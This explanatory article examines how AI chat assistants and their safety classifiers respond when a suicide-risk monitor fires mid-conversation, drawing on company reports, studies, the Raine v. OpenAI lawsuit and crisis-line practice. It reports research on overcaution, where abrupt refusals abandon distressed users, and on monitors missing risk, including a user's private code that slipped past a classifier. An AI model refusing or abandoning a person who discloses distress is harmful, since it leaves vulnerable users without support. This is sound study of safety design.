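# How a Conversational Assistant Should Respond When a Safety Monitor Fires Mid-Conversation

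## The problem: an alarm in the middle of a conversation

Conversational assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose programs that use a large language model to answer typed messages. Their makers did not design them as counselling services, but many people write to them about distress, including thoughts of suicide. Companies therefore run separate software, called a safety monitor or tripwire, that checks conversations for signs of danger as they happen. When the monitor finds such signs, the system has to respond within seconds, while the person is still in the conversation, and there is no settled answer to what it should do.

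Such conversations are a small share of a very large total. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users. If the 0.15% share has held, about 1.8 million people have such conversations each week. This figure is rough. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods matured, and the 1.2 billion may include users of products other than ChatGPT. An indicator in a chat is also not a clinical finding about the person who typed it.

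### The assistant, the monitor and the alarm

The assistant is the model that writes the replies. Its developer has already trained it to handle dangerous subjects, for instance by refusing to give instructions for self-harm. The monitor is a separate program, usually a classifier (a much smaller model that sorts text into categories). It scores how dangerous the conversation is, and an alarm occurs when the score passes a threshold and triggers some response.

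Anthropic described a monitor of this kind in December 2025. A small model scans active conversations on Claude.ai and flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. A banner then points the user to human support. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes OpenAI's layered safeguards. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, shift to supportive language, and direct people who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines. Classifiers blocked replies that went against that training. At the time, only conversations about harming other people went to human reviewers.

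Because the assistant and the monitor are separate, their assessments can conflict. The monitor may raise an alarm during a patient, sensible exchange, or after the assistant's replies have been drifting toward something harmful for an hour. It may also raise a false alarm when nobody is at risk. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch enough of the real cases.

### Four ways to respond

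*Termination* means closing the conversation so that the user cannot continue it. They may be able to open a new chat, but they would have to start over.

A *scripted fallback* is a fixed message or banner that the company wrote in advance, usually with crisis-line numbers. According to Anthropic's help page, the one in Claude may offer helplines or a digital safety plan, which is a short personal plan for coping when suicidal thoughts come up.

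*Handoff* means bringing in another person, such as a counsellor, clinician, company reviewer, relative or emergency responder. In 2026, OpenAI launched one form of it, a ChatGPT feature for connecting people at risk of suicide with someone they trust. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warned that a person in crisis may struggle to set it up.

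In *restricted mode* the assistant keeps replying but stops using its riskier functions and follows a crisis protocol. For example, it might ask whether the person is safe right now and decline to draft certain texts.

A company can combine these four, for example by showing a banner above a conversation that continues. Another outcome, *withdrawal*, fits none of them. The chat stays open and the window looks the same, but the assistant stops helping and instead refuses, changes the subject or gives only a referral.

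### A student and a novelist

Suppose a 19-year-old is talking to an assistant at two in the morning about a course they are failing. After 14 turns, the student writes that everyone would be better off without them and asks for help with a goodbye letter. The monitor's score passes the threshold.

The student is 19, so the added protections OpenAI described for users under 18 do not apply. Most of the people who might help are asleep. The system has 14 turns of text, nearly all about coursework, and it cannot see the student's face or fetch a flatmate.

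Now suppose a novelist is working on a chapter about a student who fails a course, and has been writing in the character's voice to find out how she talks. The character believes that everyone would be better off without her, and the chapter needs the letter she leaves behind. The novelist's last two messages can match the real student's word for word. A monitor like Anthropic's, which flags fiction about suicide as well as apparent danger to the user, could well raise an alarm in both conversations, and the novelist's would be a false alarm.

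Earlier turns may show which of the two is writing, if the novelist mentioned the book. But a person in danger can present their own situation as a story, and Anthropic counts fiction among the cases in which a user's intent is unclear. The company's response to this alarm therefore has to serve both people. Closing the chat would annoy the novelist and lose them some work, but it might end the only conversation the student is having.

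### Refusing a first message and refusing a fifteenth

An assistant that refuses a dangerous request at the start of a chat has little history with the user. By the fifteenth message, the student has confided in the assistant and received 14 attentive replies. They may well read the next reply as acceptance or rejection, whatever the person at the company who wrote it intended.

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. They concluded that turning to the chatbot is a deliberate way of seeking help, which many people chose because they feared judgement or did not want to burden anyone. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts at the time, so the accounts cover a much wider range of crises than the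 student's. Some people talk about their crisis only in the chat. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported the death of a 29-year-old woman who had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) study what a refusal feels like at such a point. They surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The users described an abrupt loss of support, in which a warm voice turned impersonal. One felt he "was losing a friend". A professional expected someone already hopeless to take the refusal as "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

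This evidence is limited and mixed. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal while seeking support, and the scenarios that participants rated came from news stories and Reddit threads, where bad experiences are over-represented. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, participants rated the short-term effect of a refusal 3.49 on average and the long-term effect 4.07, about the midpoint. The man who felt he was losing a friend later said that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help.

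*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) introduces the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress that a safety cut-off is suspected of causing in someone who has just opened up. This distress may discourage the person from seeking help again. The paper draws on counselling, where a therapist who ends treatment suddenly and without a transition has abandoned the client. But it is a viewpoint paper based on theory and a few user reports, and the size of the harm is unknown.

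Long conversations are harder for the assistant as well. In Anthropic's tests of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%. The multi-turn scenarios varied in severity and also tested finer points, such as whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so length alone does not explain the gap. Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations midway, including some that earlier models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%.

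OpenAI had acknowledged a related weakness that August. ChatGPT might direct someone to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. All of these results are for 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

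### Disclosures and requests

A disclosure is a user's statement that they are in distress or thinking of suicide. In a request for harmful help, the user asks the assistant to do something that would bring harm closer. Only the request gives the assistant something to decline. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two differ in what the person means and in the reply they call for, and that refusing to engage with a disclosure can itself be a safety failure.

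Researchers measured how often eight language models refused when given social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined outright, offered a referral in place of an answer, or was too generic to engage with the post. Without further instructions, most of the models almost never refused. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection of posts, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%.

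To find out why, Goel and colleagues examined the internal states of these two models. A model's internal state as it processes text is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged that state over many ordinary harmful requests and subtracted its average over harmless ones, which gave them a direction in the model's internal space that tracks refusal. Although none of this material involved suicide or self-harm, the direction predicted which disclosures the models would refuse. When the researchers erased it from the internal state, outright refusals fell from between 19% and 31% to below 1%, in samples chosen to contain many refusals. Some models, then, use the same internal direction to refuse a person in despair as they use to refuse a request for something dangerous. Goel and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models mistake one for the other.

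The student's conversation contains both a disclosure and a request. The line about everyone being better off is a disclosure and asks for nothing. The request is for a goodbye letter, which contains no dangerous information and which an assistant would write for a retiring colleague. The letter is harmful here because of who is asking. For someone who means to die, finishing it may complete one more preparation. The request is also the clearest sign of intent so far, so it is a second disclosure.

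Goel and colleagues hold that an assistant can set a firm limit on what it will do and still respond to the disclosure around the request. It could decline to write the letter but answer what the user disclosed just before asking for it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a broader version of this idea, called "safe completions", in which the model withholds the unsafe part of an answer and stays as helpful as it can with the rest. The novelist's request doesn't need this approach, because only the character has disclosed anything and the letter is for a book.

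### Two ways to fail

The system can help someone toward harm, for example by writing the student a fluent, affectionate goodbye letter. It can also abandon someone who asked for help, as it would if it closed the chat window when the student wrote about being better off gone.

Goel and colleagues found that models made to refuse less gave faulty replies to people in distress more often. They scored each reply against a list of 29 possible faults, including inattention to the person, inaccurate information and uncritical agreement. Among replies to Reddit posts, the share with at least one fault rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B after they erased the refusal direction. Both models also named the risk of suicide less often. A language model did the scoring, and each test was a single post with a single reply, so the numbers do not carry over directly to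 a fifteenth turn. They are still evidence against relying only on telling the assistant to stop refusing.

The two failures also differ in how easily a company can detect them. Harmful text stays in the log, where a reviewer, a parent or a court may later read it. When a person takes a refusal as rejection and closes the window, the log contains a refusal that complied with policy. Most benchmarks miss this second failure too because, as Tang and colleagues point out, they present single messages and measure whether the model refused when it should have.

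## How the monitor decides and whom it tells

A monitor that reads only the latest message may miss the danger in the student's request for a goodbye letter. The request looks harmless unless it is read with the sentence before it, about everyone being better off.

### From a message to an alarm

A monitor's input window is the text it reads at one time. It can be a single message, the whole conversation so far, or several conversations with the same user. A single-message window takes little compute and works well when people write plainly about suicide, but many don't. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, most of whom work at Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 real conversations with the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash (*Beyond Simulations*, 2026). One user had described a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user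 was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier that monitors Ash did not fire.

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they developed at Sword Health, a digital health company. If the student were using a chatbot with this monitor, a small classifier would read the request for a letter along with every earlier turn, and label it safe, self-harm or harm to others. If the label is safe, the assistant replies as usual. Otherwise, a second model reasons about the message more thoroughly and tries to filter out metaphor, exaggeration and reflections on a past crisis with no sign of current risk. If this model confirms the danger, the system gives the assistant a written protocol to follow in its reply.

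Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 as well as a label. The score is roughly the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in a category such as self-harm, and the company sets the threshold at which the monitor fires. If the student's message scores 0.8, the monitor fires with a threshold of 0.7 but not with a threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of risky cases in which the monitor fires, but reduces specificity, the share of safe cases in which it does not.

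The audit of Ash suggests how much the choice of threshold matters. To find cases that the live classifier had missed, Stamatis and colleagues had a language model judge each conversation four times. In the September 2025 batch, one positive verdict was enough to flag a conversation, and the judge flagged 576 of 10,000. Requiring three would have left 258, and clinicians found no one among the other 318 whose risk both the classifier and the chatbot had missed. OpenAI, by contrast, had blocked too little. In August 2025 it acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated the severity, and said it was tuning the thresholds.

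Areias and colleagues tested their monitor on 400 simulated conversations built from real posts about mental health. Five licensed psychologists marked the turns at which they saw a risk that called for action. The monitor had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85% when counted by conversation, and 57% and 96% when counted by turn. The figures differ because the monitor checks every message. It may miss the first sign of risk and catch a later one, but in a long, safe conversation it also has many chances to fire by mistake. All the false alarms in this test concerned harm to others rather than self-harm, though real conversations are likely to be messier than simulated ones.

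The monitor was often late. In the 264 conversations that the psychologists considered risky, it first raised an alarm on the same turn as they did in 55.3% of cases, one turn later in 14.0%, and two or more turns later in 20.8%. In about 8%, it never raised one. Some of this lag reflects uncertainty about when a risk begins. When more than one psychologist saw a risk, even the psychologists agreed on the exact turn only 61% of the time. For the student, however, an alarm two turns late could arrive after the assistant has written and revised the letter.

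A shorter delay, of seconds, depends on how the company connects the monitor to the assistant. The company can hold each reply until the monitor has finished, which makes every user wait. If it runs the two at the same time instead, the user may see the first lines of the letter before the monitor fires. Running a small classifier on every message and a slower model only on suspicious ones, as Areias and colleagues do, keeps the wait short for most users.

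### Carrying context from one chat to the next

Suppose the student closes the chat, opens a new one the next evening and asks only for the letter. A monitor that reads the whole conversation now has only one harmless-looking sentence to assess.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier conversations when they contain something that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them if a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, which it does not specify,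 and does not use them as general memory or to personalise replies.

OpenAI tested the May 2026 update on scenarios in which the risk became clear only gradually. In suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The update also included new training in how to use context within a single chat, so the 50% doesn't measure the effect of the summaries alone. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

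The company also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The lower factuality score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary attributed the character's despair to the novelist, ChatGPT might respond guardedly to an unrelated request the following week, and the novelist couldn't tell why from the new chat.

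### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than true ones when what it detects is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI compared the problem to medical testing, where a very good test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. Suppose a monitor reads each message separately and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It then catches 475 of the 500 messages and misses 25. It also fires on 1% of the 999,500 safe messages, which adds 9,995 false alarms. Of the 10,470 alarms, 475 are true, so the monitor's positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that are true) is 4.5%.

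In general, if *p* is the share of messages that show risk, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity:

positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

Because *p* is so small, the result depends mostly on specificity. A perfect sensitivity of 100% would raise the value only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Better specificity makes far more difference:

| Assumed specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
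|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 475 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 99.99% | 475 | about 100 | 83% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume 95% sensitivity throughout. The easiest way for a company to improve specificity is to raise the threshold, but that misses more people who are at risk. Ash's live classifier also fell short of 95%. In the September batch, it flagged 300 conversations, and clinicians confirmed 45 others that it had missed. Even if all 300 flags were correct, its sensitivity was at most 87%. In a second batch, from December 2025, it flagged 156 and missed at least 35, so its sensitivity was at most 82%.

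Stamatis and colleagues also measured positive predictive value on real conversations. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 without knowing how the language-model judge had rated them, and found six, or 1%, that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so 54.5% of its flags were right. Its specificity of 99.2% was close to the one in the first row of the table. Its positive predictive value was much higher because people use Ash to talk about their mental health, and conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm were 20 times as common as risky messages in ChatGPT. At a rate of 0.05%, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 5.6%. With only six true cases in the sample, however, the judge's real sensitivity could be much lower than 100%.

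False alarms also affect some groups of users more than others. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a screening system on 250 posts from online forums. The system caught 90% of the posts from a forum about suicide, but it also flagged about 23% of those from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, which the test counted as safe. The paper attributes this partly to the labels, because some posts labelled safe were as distressing as the ones the system was meant to catch. If 1% of the million messages came from people in a similar state, and the monitor made mistakes about them at the same rate, they would account for about 2,300 false alarms. A company that expects false alarms to come mainly from novelists will overlook many people who are depressed but in no immediate danger, and who may be upset by a sudden change in the assistant.

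A monitor can do better than in this example by looking for repeated signs across a conversation, since three high scores in a row are usually stronger evidence than one. But the novelist's chapter would also produce a run of high scores, so counting them does not solve every case.

### Who receives the signal

Under these assumptions, a monitor with 99% specificity raises 21 false alarms for every true one. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the alarm triggers, and that depends on which part of the system receives it.

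The simplest recipient of the monitor's alert is the interface, the page or app where the user types. The banner in Claude works this way. Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm says the monitor looks for users at risk, fiction on these themes, and people asking how to help someone else in distress. The banner directs users to crisis services through a partner organisation, ThroughLine. These services vary by region and offer help by phone, text or chat.

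A father who asks how to talk to his suicidal daughter can therefore see the same banner as the student, and so can the novelist. Anthropic doesn't consider these alarms mistakes. The father may well want the number, and the novelist can ignore it. The company can show the banner widely because it inconveniences users so little. The same broad signal would be a poor reason to close a chat or telephone anyone, because it means only that crisis resources might be useful, not that the user is in danger.

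An interface can also terminate the conversation by closing the text box, but it can't change what the assistant writes. If the alarm goes only to the interface, the student could see a helpline number above a finished goodbye letter. Anthropic relies on Claude's training to prevent this. Claude is supposed to recognise distress itself, stay supportive and encourage the user to seek human help. The protocol mentions no signal from the monitor to Claude.

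The monitor can instead pass the alarm to the assistant, usually as an added instruction that the user does not see. The instruction can tell the assistant to ask about safety, decline certain tasks and keep talking, which makes restricted mode possible. Areias and colleagues, whose system passes on the alarm this way, think most existing guardrails detect a risk but do little to shape the reply. OpenAI takes a blunter approach and blocks unsafe replies, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. Blocking can stop a harmful letter, but someone still has to decide what the student will see instead.

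An assistant may also respond well when no alarm reaches it. In the Ash audit, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the live classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm. A monitor and a well-trained assistant can each catch cases the other misses, provided they do not both miss the same ones.

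When the monitor raises an alarm, a router, the software that chooses which model answers, can move the conversation to a safer model. OpenAI was doing this by October 2025.

A handoff needs a human recipient, who need not be a reviewer at the company. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's parental controls can send safety notifications to a teenager's parents, and that the company was preparing a trusted contact feature to do something similar for adults. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. People are slower than software and there are fewer of them, so a company cannot send them every weak signal. At two minutes each, the 10,470 alarms in the example would take about 350 hours to read.

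### *Raine v. OpenAI*: flags without a response

A monitor can also detect danger without any of these recipients acting on it. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, alleges that this happened with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent from September 2024 until his death. The family alleges that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that the flags grew from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. They argue that OpenAI could have stopped conversations about suicide and self-harm, since ChatGPT already refused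 requests for copyrighted text, but chose not to.

If these numbers are right, the threshold was not the main problem, because even a strict one of 90% would have produced 23 alarms for a single user. The growing number of flags was a warning too, but software that scores each message separately would not detect it. The family also alleges that the software missed the last image Adam uploaded, scoring it 0% for self-harm although months of earlier conversations made its meaning clear. A wider input window might have helped with that image, but it would have made no difference to the 377 messages that the software did flag.

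In its court filing of November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. They added that he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that he had reached out to people who ignored him. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to blame everyone else. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It had given the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

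The two sides disagree about what caused the death, but the family's count of 377 flags and OpenAI's count of 100 referrals could both be accurate. ChatGPT is trained to refer users to crisis lines, and it can do so many times while the monitor's scores are only logged. This is consistent with OpenAI's August 2025 description of its safeguards, in which human reviewers handled only threats to other people. These facts don't establish whether a different response would have saved Adam's life.

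The case is still open. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that it proceed together with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 in all. In August, Judge Ethan P. Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on December 1, 2026, that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

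## What clinicians and crisis lines do at the same moment

Clinicians and crisis-line counsellors were answering suicidal disclosures long before chat monitors existed. They start by asking the person, rather than working out whether an alarm is true. If the student had texted a crisis line, the counsellor would have asked directly about suicide early on and let the answer guide the rest of the conversation.

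In the United States, the student would probably have reached the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that take calls, texts and web chats. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 23.3 million contacts from the launch in July 2022 to March 2026. About a third came in writing, so 988's counsellors, like an assistant, often have only typed words to go on.

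### From the disclosure to a safety plan

A trained person first acknowledges what they have heard, without arguing or hurrying to fix it. With the student, they might say that the night sounds hard and thank them for sharing that. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, helpline staff say that a good relationship and open talk about suicide best encourage young people to disclose risk.

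Counsellors next ask directly about suicide. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires them to do this in every conversation, whatever the person's reason for getting in touch. The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text or chat. Counsellors ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. They use the second answer to judge whether it is safe to keep talking or whether something has to happen first. Counsellors can use their own words as long as they get the same information.

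Research has not supported the common worry that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head. Asking everyone also removes the need for a threshold. The novelist could answer in one line that the letter is for a chapter, and carry on. A monitor with a positive predictive value of 4.5% would be a poor basis for closing chats, but a much better one for asking a question. The comparison with crisis lines is imperfect because people who contact a suicide line expect the subject to come up. Someone with long-standing depression who is asked every time they mention their mood may start to leave things out.

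If the answer is yes, the counsellor or clinician gauges how serious the thoughts are. A common tool is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which researchers at Columbia University led in developing. It sorts suicidal thoughts into five levels:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up
2. general thoughts of ending one's life
3. thoughts that include a method, without any intent to act
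4. some intent to act, without a specific plan
5. a specific plan and the intent to carry it out

The student's remark about everyone being better off might not reach even the first level. The goodbye letter is more serious, because a separate question covers behaviour, including preparation, and the scale lists writing a suicide note as an example. On the usual scoring, a student who denied having a plan but had started the letter that night would still count as high risk.

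988's counsellors assess desire, intent, capability and buffers. Desire includes hopelessness and psychological pain as well as suicidal thoughts. Capability is the person's ability to act on those thoughts, and buffers are things that hold the person back, such as other people or a sense of purpose. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) explains that desire is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk unless the person also has both intent and capability. It adds that buffers may be decisive when the person has desire and only one of the other two, but may make no difference when all three are present.

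This model rests on reasoning, and Gould and colleagues knew of no test of how well it identifies imminent risk. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, adds that two counsellors may judge the same caller differently. Drapeau also cites the argument that any prediction of imminent suicide is illusory because risk changes from minute to minute. An assessment is therefore more useful for choosing the next step than for forecasting what someone will do.

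The counsellor may next try to reduce the person's access to means of suicide. They ask whether the person has anything within reach that they would use and, if so, how to make it harder to get to, perhaps by giving it to a flatmate. Acute suicidal crises often pass, and the added distance allows time for that to happen.

The other is a safety plan. Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, both American psychologists, developed the version in widest use. The person and the clinician write it together, in six parts:

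1. warning signs that a crisis is starting
2. things the person can do alone to cope
3. people and places that offer distraction
4. friends or relatives to ask for help
5. professionals and services to contact
6. ways to make the surroundings safer

Parts two to five of the safety plan start with what the person can do alone and end with what needs a professional. Someone in crisis goes to the next step when one fails. The plan replaces the older "no-suicide contract", in which a patient promised not to attempt suicide. In an interview for HCPLive's *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior*, Stanley objected that only the patient gives anything in such a contract. Patients had told her that the contract helped the clinician or the institution feel better.

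Stanley, Brown and colleagues published the best-known test of the plan in 2018. According to Psychiatric News (2018), they enrolled 1,640 adults who had come to one of nine veterans' emergency departments in a suicidal crisis and did not need to be admitted to hospital. Five departments offered a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, while four gave their usual care. SPRC's *Safety Planning Intervention versus Usual Care* reports that over the next six months, patients who received the plan and the calls were half as likely to show suicidal behaviour and twice as likely to attend mental health appointments. The study compared departments, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the effect. It also cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

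A second trial, with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients in eight hospitals, had the same difficulty. It combined screening, safety planning and phone check-ins, and Brown University (2017) reported a 20% lower relative risk of a new attempt and 30% fewer attempts in total. The evidence is good for safety planning with follow-up calls but thinner for planning alone, and *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* cautions that planning does not work well with every caller.

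Follow-up is therefore part of the treatment. 988 counsellors end a conversation by offering follow-up if the person needs it. In a study by Gould and colleagues, about two-thirds of the counsellors were responsible for calling suicidal callers back within 48 hours.

The conversation itself also seems to help. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) describes an early study in which callers rated their hopelessness and intent to die lower at the end of a call than at the start. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies of telephone lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. Before-and-after ratings can't show how much of this improvement would have happened without the call.

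### When the risk is imminent

The 988 Lifeline's guide defines imminent risk as a counsellor's belief, based on what they have learned, that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon if nobody acts. Someone who says they want and intend to die, and is able to act on that intent, may meet the definition.

Even then, the counsellor begins with *active engagement*, which means building enough trust that the person helps to secure their own safety. The counsellor then looks for the *least invasive intervention* that will work, such as a safety plan, a friend who comes over, or a mobile crisis team that travels to the person.

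*Active rescue*, which means sending emergency services without the person's consent, is a last resort. A counsellor may do it only if an attempt is already in progress, or if the person is still unwilling or unable to act for their own safety after the counsellor has tried everything less invasive. In both cases, the 988 Lifeline requires it. A supervisor must be available at all hours to give advice. A supervisor also reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a more collaborative approach could have kept the person safe.

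The network adopted this order after finding that counsellors had done too little. Researchers who listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 in which an attempt was in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of these calls, and the caller changed their mind in eight. In the other 19, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger.

Gould and colleagues then looked at what counsellors did under the new policy. Over nine months in 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk, 491 calls in all. They secured the caller's cooperation in at least one step on 76.4% of the calls. The main steps were these, and a single call could involve several:

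| Step | Share of 491 calls |
|---|---|
| Caller agreed to act to reduce the risk, for example through a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to a follow-up call | 28.9% |
| Caller agreed to involve someone who could keep them safe | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to get rid of the means | 13.2% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| Counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation | 24.6% |

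On 39.1% of the calls, the risk fell enough during the conversation that nobody needed to send emergency services. The counsellors had judged all these callers to be at imminent risk, so this is a strong argument for continuing to talk. However, the figure comes from the counsellors' own reports, and the study did not follow up with the callers.

Counsellors intervened without consent much less often when they rated the caller as engaged with them (18.2% of calls) than when engagement was low (53.7%). Some of this gap must come from differences in risk, because the callers at the lowest risk were also the most engaged. Whether the counsellor was a volunteer or paid also seems to matter. Volunteers intervened without consent on 42.7% of their calls and paid staff on 23.7%, although this comparison does not adjust for how much danger the callers were in.

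988 centres rarely dispatch emergency services. In Drapeau's figures, the most recent detailed ones, centres that reported on imminent risk between late 2019 and September 2023 did so on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%. Of the 66,209 calls classed as imminent risk, about a quarter led to a dispatch with consent and another quarter to one without. If the 2.0% rate still holds, the 460,264 calls that GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) lists for September 2025 would have led to about 9,200 dispatches.

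These numbers are uncertain. Only some centres reported, and fewer did so over time. Centres also work differently. In a 2007 sample of four, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. The totals also include 5,578 dispatches, about one in seven, in which responders could not find the person.

### The dispute over rescue without consent

988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) argues for keeping active rescue as a last resort. Most suicidal people remain ambivalent about dying until the crisis ends, and someone who calls a suicide prevention line is probably showing the part of them that wants to live. Acute distress also narrows thinking and may leave a person unable to see any other way to end the pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs can impair judgement further. On this view, refusing help during a crisis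 is weak evidence of what the person wants. Lifeline Australia follows a similar practice.

Trans Lifeline, an American peer-support line whose operators are all transgender, will call the authorities only if the caller asks, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child-abuse law requires it. *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains the line's view that a police visit can itself endanger a caller. Police may hurt or humiliate the person. The visit may reveal to a young caller's family that they are trans, and some have lost their homes as a result. An ambulance bill can leave a poor caller homeless. These harms are among the things that make trans people suicidal, so intervening could increase the caller's risk of suicide.

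Trans Lifeline's other argument is about trust. Callers often ask whether the operator will call someone if they say how they feel, and many will not talk about anything, even everyday matters, until the operator says no. In the line's 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. The fear extends well beyond trans people. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that 988 would send the police if they used it.

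The 988 Lifeline accepts much of this. It trains its counsellors on the danger of police encounters, especially for people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and disabled people. It also acknowledges that an involuntary intervention can leave people with trauma, shame and debt, and can deter them from seeking help again. Some critics think 988 has mostly changed its wording. When it dropped the term "active rescue" from its policy in 2022, former crisis line director Jess Stohlmann-Rainey told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that "in a functional way, it is not that different".

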